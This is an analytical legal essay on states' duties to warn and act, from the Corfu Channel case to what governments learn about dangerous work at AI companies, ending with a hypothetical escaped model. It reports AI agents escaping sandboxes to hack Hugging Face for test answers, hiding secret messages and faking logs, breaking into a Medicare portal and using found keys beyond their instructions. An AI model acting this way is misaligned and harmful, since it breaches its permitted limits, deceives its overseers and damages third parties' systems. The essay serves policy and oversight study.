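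On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of the state, and the militants its agents, once Khomeini and other state organs had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. Before then Iran was responsible for knowingly failing to protect the embassy, but not for the attack itself.

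The judgment should be read narrowly. Iran had a "special duty" under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations to protect embassies, and it received direct appeals for help during the attack. The Court therefore did not have to decide what Iran would have owed a foreign-owned shop, or what it should have done if it had heard only a rumour. The Court noted that Iran was aware of its legal obligations, but did not say that a state must be aware of its obligations to breach them.

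### Mines that a state lays itself

Nicaragua's case against the United States involved minelaying as well as arms for the contras. In early 1984, after the president authorised the operation, people working for an American government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The explosions injured people and damaged property. The United States issued no public and official warning before or after the mines were laid.

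The International Court of Justice called laying mines in another state's waters in peacetime unlawful in itself. It found that a state also violates the humanitarian principles behind the Hague Convention of 1907 if it lays mines where foreign ships have a right to sail and gives no warning at all (paragraph 215). The Court had not relied on that wartime treaty in 1949, but it now reasoned that if even states at war must take precautions for peaceful shipping, a state at peace has no excuse for failing to warn. Fourteen of the fifteen judges supported this finding, including the American judge, Schwebel, who disagreed with much of the rest of the judgment.

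Nobody had to prove that the United States knew about the mines, because its own agency had arranged the mine-laying. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what a state must know about mines laid by someone else. It does show that failing to warn is a separate wrong from creating the danger.

### Written duties to notify

The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm contain several duties to share information. Unlike those articles, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a binding treaty. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had announced the disaster only two days after the explosion, when Swedish instruments had already detected the fallout.

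| Provision | What triggers it | Who must hear | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | An assessment indicates a risk of significant transboundary harm | States likely to be affected | Before the activity goes ahead |
| Article 11 | A neighbour has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk, and asks | The neighbour | Within a reasonable time |
| Article 12 | Information useful for prevention becomes available | The states concerned | In a timely manner |
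| Article 13 | The activity carries a risk of such harm | The public likely to be affected, at home or abroad | Not specified |
| Article 17 | An emergency occurs | States likely to be affected | Without delay, by the fastest means |
| 1986 convention | A nuclear accident causes or may cause a release that could affect safety abroad | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | At once |

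Article 8 applies to private projects as well as the state's own. The government must send its analysis along with the raw data, and if it realises only later that another country is at risk, it must tell that country too. The International Law Commission traced this duty to the "elementary considerations of humanity" in the 1949 judgment. That reads somewhat too much into the judgment, because Albania had to warn ships about mines already in the water, whereas article 8 deals with projects that have not yet been built. The duty under article 8 also arises from the result of an assessment rather than from awareness of an actual hazard.

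Article 11 helps a country that is worried about a neighbour's activity but has heard nothing from that neighbour. The worried country must give documented reasons for its request and have more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". The Commission chose this threshold partly because the other country may have to suspend the activity while the two governments talk. A request needs more evidence if it could cause more disruption.

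The duty to share information can continue after the activity ends. The Commission's example is nuclear waste, which needs monitoring long after the plant that produced it has closed.

Under the nuclear convention, a *likely* release is enough to trigger the duty to report. The convention is less clear about an accident that a plant's operator hides from its own government. The duty arises from the accident, and the text does not mention what officials know, but a government can't report an accident it has not heard about. The convention partly deals with this by requiring each state to name a contact point that is always available, so a government that left its contact point unstaffed would have a poor excuse for a late report.

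### Whether secrecy excuses silence

A government might reply that a warning would reveal something it is entitled to hide, such as a coastal defence, an informant or a company's design. Article 14 of the prevention articles lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, but the state must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it can.

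The International Law Commission called this a narrow exception and applied it to articles 8, 12 and 13. It did not list article 17, which covers emergencies. That omission is sensible, because a neighbouring state can wait for some details of a planned factory but needs to know immediately if a tank has burst. The exception for industrial secrets is easier to abuse, because each state's own law normally decides what counts as a secret.

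Even in war, the 1907 convention requires states to announce areas made dangerous by mines "as soon as military exigencies permit", so military necessity can delay the notice but not cancel it. The nuclear convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including military reactors, although reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. A state may mark some of the details it sends as confidential, but it must still send them.

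It is usually possible to warn people without revealing a secret. Albania could have told ships to stay out of the channel off Saranda without saying who had laid the mines, or why. A chemical company's neighbours need to know which gas might escape and what to do about it, but they rarely need to know the manufacturing process. A government also can't use its own secrecy laws to justify a failure to warn, because domestic law is no defence to a breach of international law.

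The argument is strongest when a warning would reveal the secret. Suppose that the police have one informant in a gang that plans to mine a ferry route, and that a public warning would probably get him killed. The police could arrest the gang before it sails, or the port could close the route on the pretext of engineering works. If neither is possible, the choice is between the informant's life and the passengers'. The 1949 judgment gives no guidance on that choice, because Albania never claimed to be protecting anyone by its silence.

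## What governments know about dangerous work at private AI companies

AI companies test new models for months before selling them, and some of their most dangerous work happens in that period, on models that nobody outside the company has seen. Officials can learn about this work from legally required reports, their own tests of a model, or what companies choose to publish. As of December 2026, the reporting laws cover few incidents and the tests are voluntary, so several governments have heard about serious incidents only from a company's announcement or a late email.

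### California's law and the Hugging Face hack

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the company has released them. A developer generally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Reports under the 15-day deadline go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

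Very few incidents qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four categories require harm that has already happened:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophe occurs, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

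The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

A report can also be very short. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials may not learn how the model got past its safeguards or when the company first noticed.

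OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the law its first serious test in July 2026. It was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. For the test, it had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software around the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, to get the test answers. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, the intrusion lasted several days and spread to accounts on other services before Hugging Face detected it.

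Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

He was probably right given what was known then, since nobody had been hurt and the deception category was a doubtful fit. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. But later that month two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the deception category applies. People would still dispute whether the hack showed a materially greater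 risk of catastrophe, and it is odd to make a company settle that question before it has to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint, because reports are supposed to provide the information needed to judge an incident.

SB 53 has a second reporting channel, aimed at unreleased models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the office's reporting page. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. They could be the most useful information any government receives, because companies must send them even when there has been no accident. However, the state gets only a summary, and the company decides how thorough the assessment is. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments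 gives companies a reason to do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, which is not much for a company of that size.

CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request. The office shares them with the governor and the legislature, though it may first black out what companies describe as trade secrets. From 2027 it will also publish a report on the incidents it hears about. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

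OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the head of another AI company, who thought the requirement might be sensible but might also hurt OpenAI's smaller competitors. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a detailed guide to carrying out SB 53, lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still has to make.

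### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a reportable incident exactly as California does. It requires companies to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an incident has occurred could therefore report later in New York than in California.

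Illinois has enacted a law with the same definition and, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, is the first state to require outside audits. An auditor could find problems that a company has missed or played down, but the state would not necessarily know about them.

The European Union's AI Act, as written, imposes a wider duty. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other companies have signed, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other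 kinds of harm.

According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. European officials therefore received a report about an American company's experiment, though the United States did not require such a report. It is doubtful how far the Act obliged OpenAI to send it, because the Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, property damage or disruption of infrastructure, and the hack caused little such harm.

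The Act is also unclear about unreleased models. Its duties attach to models that a company places on the European market, and a recital in its preamble suggests that a model used only internally may fall outside them. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model exists but not what it did in testing.

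### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override these state laws, so far without success.

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme instead. Companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency and other agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models are covered. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous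 mainly because it could help someone make a virus might not be covered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that the details of the review were still not public.

The government could not easily make the scheme compulsory. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes a commentator who found no obvious basis in existing national-security law for forcing a company to submit a model and thought Congress would have to provide one.

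China's compulsory rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Since 2023, a company offering generative AI that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. The same rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to people in China, so an experiment inside a Chinese laboratory would come to light under a different law, if at all. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. That deadline is shorter than any in California or the EU, but it applies only to incidents serious enough to count. Chinese officials may well learn more through informal contacts, about which outsiders know little.

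| Route | Who receives it | What it contains | How fast | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons, short description, whether internal use was involved | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Most incidents that hurt nobody |
| California, internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the company's own risk assessments | Every three months, or on the company's schedule | The assessments themselves |
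| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident report | 72 hours after the company's determination | Most incidents that hurt nobody |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious incidents and measures to correct them | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | Possibly, models used only in-house |
| US executive order | National Security Agency and other federal agencies | Early access to a model | Up to 30 days before release | Anything a company prefers not to submit |
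| China, 2023 rules | Cyberspace Administration | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch | Models not offered to the public |

### What government testers see

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute do most of the known government testing of Western models. Both depend on the companies' consent. CAISI has voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CPO Magazine, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar ones with its predecessor in 2024. CAISI's director has confirmed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*.

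Only some of the results are public. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They got round most of the safeguards they tried on the Claude model. The o1 model solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, against 35 per cent for the best model they compared it with. Both models are long obsolete, but the reports give a fair idea of what governments learn from this kind of access.

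In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that the companies' safeguards were improving. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model, but more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

Testing can also lead to quick fixes. In 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a working day.

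These tests are useful for finding out what a model can do, but they are badly timed for learning about accidents inside a company. The Hugging Face hack happened during OpenAI's own evaluation of a model it had not released. An official who receives a nearly finished model a month before launch might learn that it is good at hacking, but would not learn what earlier versions had done unless the company mentioned it. A model that a company builds only for its own researchers may never reach the testers.

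### What anyone can read

Companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. These cards can be long and surprisingly candid, but they generally appear on the day of release. Anthropic made an exception in April 2026, when it published one for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

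OpenAI also publishes reports on individual incidents, including some that involve unreleased models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions one about an internal model that posted a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. No American law would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. Reports like these are probably the best public evidence of what happens inside AI companies, but the companies could stop publishing them at any time.

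Independent investigators also depend on the company for access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face incident but restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. To establish what OpenAI knew before the hack, and when, an investigator would have to examine the matters that the agreement excluded.

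International scientific reports give governments much more general information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments support and more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research on the risks of general-purpose AI. It also warns that models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested, so test results may not show how they will act in use. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarise the evidence each year, but excluded military uses from its work. A government that reads these reports can't easily claim to be unaware that general-purpose AI is risky. But neither the experts nor the panel can demand a company's files, so their reports won't reveal that a particular model has escaped.

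Governments also repeat what companies say. On 31 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, restated OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face incident in its bulletin *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an unreleased research model on tasks that involved searching the web. The model was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups (the requests computers make to find websites' addresses) and used it to reach a public chatbot.

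OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

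OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It announced this decision on Friday 25 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told any government about the escape before it told the public. TechSpot's account does not mention a notification. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had warned federal agencies about separate incidents in the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case agents used developer keys they had found online to get Census Bureau data, and in another they reposted public information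 from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the escape either, since nobody was hurt and a model that uses a gap in a filter has not obviously deceived anyone. If OpenAI had said nothing, California and the federal government would have had no obvious way to find out.

The summer incidents were different because the agents interacted with government systems, which gave officials a chance to notice for themselves, though it isn't clear that they did. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence that its website or data were affected.

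### An email about Medicare

The best-documented case of how such information is passed on comes from Australia, because a senator obtained almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

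OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The email was specific and useful. In it, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

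Nobody at the agency saw the email until the following afternoon, when staff did their daily inbox check. They started testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on *Guardian* reporting, the agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

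The centre of government learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently had not noticed it. The company then held the information for at least 29 days, and Australian officials took the last nine to pass it on. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

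The company was clearly responsible for most of the delay after the discovery. But the nine days passed after a government agency had received a precise written warning about its own computer. A busy agency presumably gets many worthless tips at such an address, but an email from a leading AI company about a break-in by its own model should have been easy to pick out if anyone had been looking on the first day.

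The email went to the country whose system the agent had entered. It is not clear whether OpenAI also told American officials in June, August or September, and no federal law required it to.

### Thousands of flaws with known locations

Governments also hear about AI-related dangers that have an exact location, such as a flaw in a particular part of a program. AI models now find such flaws much faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws discovered with AI. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* described a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a recorded fix.

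Most of the remaining flaws will probably do no harm. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of all recorded flaws, according to a November report by the French technology site Clubic. If that share held for the unfixed flaws in the ledger, attackers would exploit about 70 of them, but nobody can predict which ones. The ledger may also undercount repairs, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without telling the finder.

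Anthropic and the maintainers know where each of these flaws is. An official who reads the ledger learns how many there are, which is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether its software is affected. Publishing the details before the flaws are repaired would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them.

Governments differ in what they learn beyond the totals. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours, but only once attackers are actively exploiting it. The United States has no general requirement of either kind. The Chinese government may therefore have the most complete official list of unrepaired flaws, and other governments worry that it could use such a list for its own hacking.

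### Information that stays in one place

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how this sharing works in detail. In principle, four competing companies could know about a danger that no government knows about.

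Information that reaches a government may go no further than the agency that received it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of their internal models. They argue that an assessment that matters for national security is of little use if it stays with a state agency in Illinois. Conversely, the federal scheme's benchmark is classified, so state officials in California, who have the legal power to demand reports, may not know which models the National Security Agency considers dangerous.

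Governments share even less with each other. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to exchange information about AI dangers, according to Condon, although Trump said soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under a confidentiality agreement. Without one, the US government may never see a report that an American company files with EU regulators.

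## When knowledge about AI would oblige a state to act

No international court has yet decided what a government must do when it learns that a private AI company on its territory is doing dangerous work. The lawyers who have written about this extend older rules on pollution, war and the right to life. They disagree about whether those rules apply to AI and, if so, how much a government must know first.

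### The case for an existing duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, make the boldest argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They rely on the precautionary principle, which the International Court of Justice also applied in its climate opinion.

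This works only if the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment. Druzin and his co-authors point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that lets governments impose provisional restrictions while the evidence is incomplete. These examples show that governments take precautions over health as well as nature, but the WTO agreement only permits such restrictions and does not require them. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge a weaker reading of the whole principle, on which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. On that reading, a government could use the principle to defend restricting a risky model against a trade complaint, but it would break no rule by doing nothing. They also cite a WTO panel's 2006 finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised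 the principle as general law.

The second half of the argument, about the right to life, is stronger. The European Court of Human Rights has required police to act on a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further in 2019, saying that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. In Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), the committee considered the danger to islanders from sea-level rise expected in 10 to 15 years, but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life.

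On this view, a government knows enough to have a duty once credible experts describe a grave danger. It must then assess the danger and set up a system to license and supervise AI companies. Druzin and colleagues leave open what rules those companies should follow. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise holds that international law and most national laws entitle people to their governments' protection from catastrophic AI harm.

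*The Anthropic Case, Frontier Models, and State Positive Duties* (2026), a preprint about the restricted release of Claude Mythos, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that no existing legal framework recognises state duties over such models. Both positions seem overstated. No treaty deals specifically with the catastrophic risks of frontier models, but general duties still apply when a technology is new. A government also cannot excuse itself simply by saying that the developer is a private company. Penelope Ridings, the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur on due diligence, reminded European legal advisers in September 2025 that, according to the climate opinion, a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

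### Two rules with different triggers

In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) make a more cautious argument, mostly about military AI. The two lawyers, who also wrote about cyber due diligence, drafted the chapter in 2021, before the current generation of models. They distinguish two duties that other writers often treat as one.

According to Coco and Dias, the Corfu Channel duty depends on whether a state knew or should have known about an act contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule, the basis of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, requires only a risk of significant harm, so scientific uncertainty is less of an obstacle to applying it. Coco and Dias would require the utmost care over even the slightest chance of a malfunction in AI that controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities.

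They are less convincing about what a state should have known. They think a state may have constructive knowledge of *any* harm that results from using AI in situations it was not trained for, since researchers have documented that it can fail in them. That would put every government on notice of almost every failure. They also give a narrower and better example, in which a state lets its companies use facial recognition software on ethnic groups abroad that the software was never trained to recognise. Officials in that state could find out which software was being used, who was using it and who might suffer.

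Two works also make a state's duty depend on foreseeable harm. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) argues that the Geneva Conventions require states to prevent foreseeable violations from the design of a military AI system onwards. That duty would cover a private developer's work for an army, but not an experiment with no connection to war. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, starts with the companies that rent out computing power, because they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. He would have states set how strictly they regulate these companies according to several factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm and knowledge of the risk. He does not claim that the companies themselves have duties under international law.

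### Why a minefield is a poor model for AI

A moored mine stays in place and explodes if a ship touches it, so anyone who saw mines off Saranda knew where the danger was and that it could sink a ship. Without further study, a state that learns about a dangerous AI model rarely knows both where the danger is and what harm it could do.

A model that can do harm, for example by breaking into a waterworks, may never do so, depending on who uses it, what tools they give it and how well its safeguards work. It also has no fixed location, since anyone who obtains a copy of its weights can run it in another country. A warning to stay away from a particular place would therefore be useless. People who run vulnerable software need the warning, wherever they are.

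Testing a model is also less conclusive than sweeping a channel. After the Royal Navy swept the Corfu Channel and found nothing, captains had good reason to trust the result until somebody laid new mines. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and their test would detect the skill 7 times out of 10. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent, even if the test never gives false alarms. The result can also go out of date as soon as somebody connects the model to better tools.

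Finally, clearing a minefield in peacetime deprives nobody of anything worth keeping, but stopping an AI model could. The skill that lets a model attack a waterworks could also help engineers find and repair the same weakness.

These differences help the government by making it harder to prove that officials knew of a specific danger, but they also mean that copies of the model may spread while the government waits for certainty. While the model is still inside the company, a chemical store is a closer comparison than the minefield. The minefield becomes a useful comparison again if the model has escaped and officials know which computers it is running on and whom it is attacking.

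### One model in four stages

Suppose a private company in one country, Norland, is training a model called Heron. Another country, Estmark, has waterworks that run on old control software, and an intruder could make them put a dangerous amount of chlorine in the water. The table gives Norland's duties under two readings of the law. The narrow reading requires a state to act only if it actually knows of a specific danger, while under the wide reading a foreseeable and serious risk is enough.

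| What happens | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warn about advanced AI in general | No duty | Assess the risk and set up supervision |
| A Norland government test finds that Heron can take over waterworks | Possibly a duty to warn Estmark, but this is doubtful | Warn Estmark and require safeguards |
| Norland receives a report that Heron has escaped and is attacking Estmark | Warn, stop the attack if possible, and investigate | The same, and Norland also answers for poor supervision beforehand |
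| Norland closes its testing office or leaves reports unread | No new duty, but it still answers for what it already knew | Norland breaches its duty to assess |

### Experts warn about AI in general

The first stage is the easiest to prove because the warnings are public, so it hardly matters which ministry read them. Estmark could also quote Norland's own ministers, much as Britain used Albania's statements about its vigilance. Druzin and colleagues have collected real examples of such statements. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. China's representative at that year's AI Safety Summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable".

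This evidence would show that Norland knew advanced AI could be dangerous, but not that it knew anything about Heron. Norland therefore has no duty under the narrow reading. Under the wide reading, it must at least find out which companies on its territory are training powerful models and what those models might do.

Norland could object that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and his co-authors quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is disputed, and that regulators should wait until they know more.

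The strength of this objection depends on what the government is being asked to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, and experts put the yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between £100 million and £10 billion a year. A testing office that costs £5 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile across that whole range. Halting development would remove all the risk but might cost £2 billion a year in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the more pessimistic experts are right. The experts' disagreement is therefore a good reason not to stop Heron yet, but it doesn't justify leaving Heron untested.

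Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would reject the office too. But McGinnis's advice to wait for better knowledge makes sense only if somebody is gathering that knowledge. Even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided governments choose the least costly means.

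### A government test finds the dangerous skill

Norland's testing institute now reports that Heron can take over the type of control system that Estmark's waterworks use. The institute is part of the state, and finding such dangers is its job, so its knowledge should count as Norland's even if no minister has seen the report.

A strict reader of the 1949 judgment could still say Norland has no duty, because the judgment concerned acts that infringe another state's rights and nobody is using Heron against Estmark. A more generous reader would compare Norland's position with Albania's once British ships were approaching, because Norland knows about both the danger and the people exposed to it. That comparison is weak because the mines were already in the water, whereas Heron is still on the company's computers.

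Under the wide reading, Norland should tell Estmark which software to repair and require better safeguards before the company releases Heron. It should warn Estmark privately to avoid tipping off attackers. Repairing the waterworks may be more useful than restricting one model. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's note, reports fears that models anyone can download might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos within six months. If they did, restricting Heron would mostly just delay the danger.

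The company could object that developing AI is lawful. That objection might help under the Corfu Channel duty, but not under the no-harm rule, which covers lawful activities. Norland can therefore ask for better locks on the building where the model is kept without accusing the company of anything.

Norland could also argue that it had no power to interfere, but that would be hard to maintain if it had intervened before. Iran's earlier protection of the American embassy undermined any claim that it lacked the means to act. Similarly, a government that has restricted one AI model will find it awkward to say that it could do nothing about the next. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the Trump administration's restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and a government-supervised rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

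Estmark's main difficulty is proof, since Norland has probably classified the test report. Estmark might be able to show that the institute had Heron on a certain date, and that a system card published later described the same skill. Norland's behaviour could be stronger evidence. If it urgently repaired its own waterworks a week after the test and told nobody abroad, the most likely explanation is that the institute had found something. If the repairs were routine, Norland could easily show this with maintenance records, which are much less sensitive than the test report.

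Druzin and colleagues would prefer to make developers prove that their products are safe. Their reason, borrowed from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, is that the party creating a danger often holds the information about it. But they concede that this approach lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the pulp mills case. The idea has made more progress in private lawsuits. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes reforms and proposals that would presume a fault in an AI system and require the developer to disprove it. Such a presumption would help someone suing the developer, but would not show what Norland's government knew.

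### Heron escapes

On a Monday morning the company reports to a regional emergency office that Heron got out of its test environment on Saturday. It is running on rented servers in Norland and has tried to enter one of Estmark's waterworks. The regional office does not tell the national cyber agency until Wednesday.

These facts satisfy even the narrow reading. A regional office is an organ of the state, so Norland has known since Monday that a particular model is attacking a particular target. Because the attack could poison water, a few hours is a reasonable time to pass on the report, and two days is far too long.

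Norland must warn Estmark, and it can do so before it understands how Heron escaped. It should also have the company cut off Heron's access and the cloud provider shut down the servers. If Heron has copied itself to a third country, Norland can only pass on the addresses and ask for help. An investigation can come later, but officials need to preserve the logs at once.

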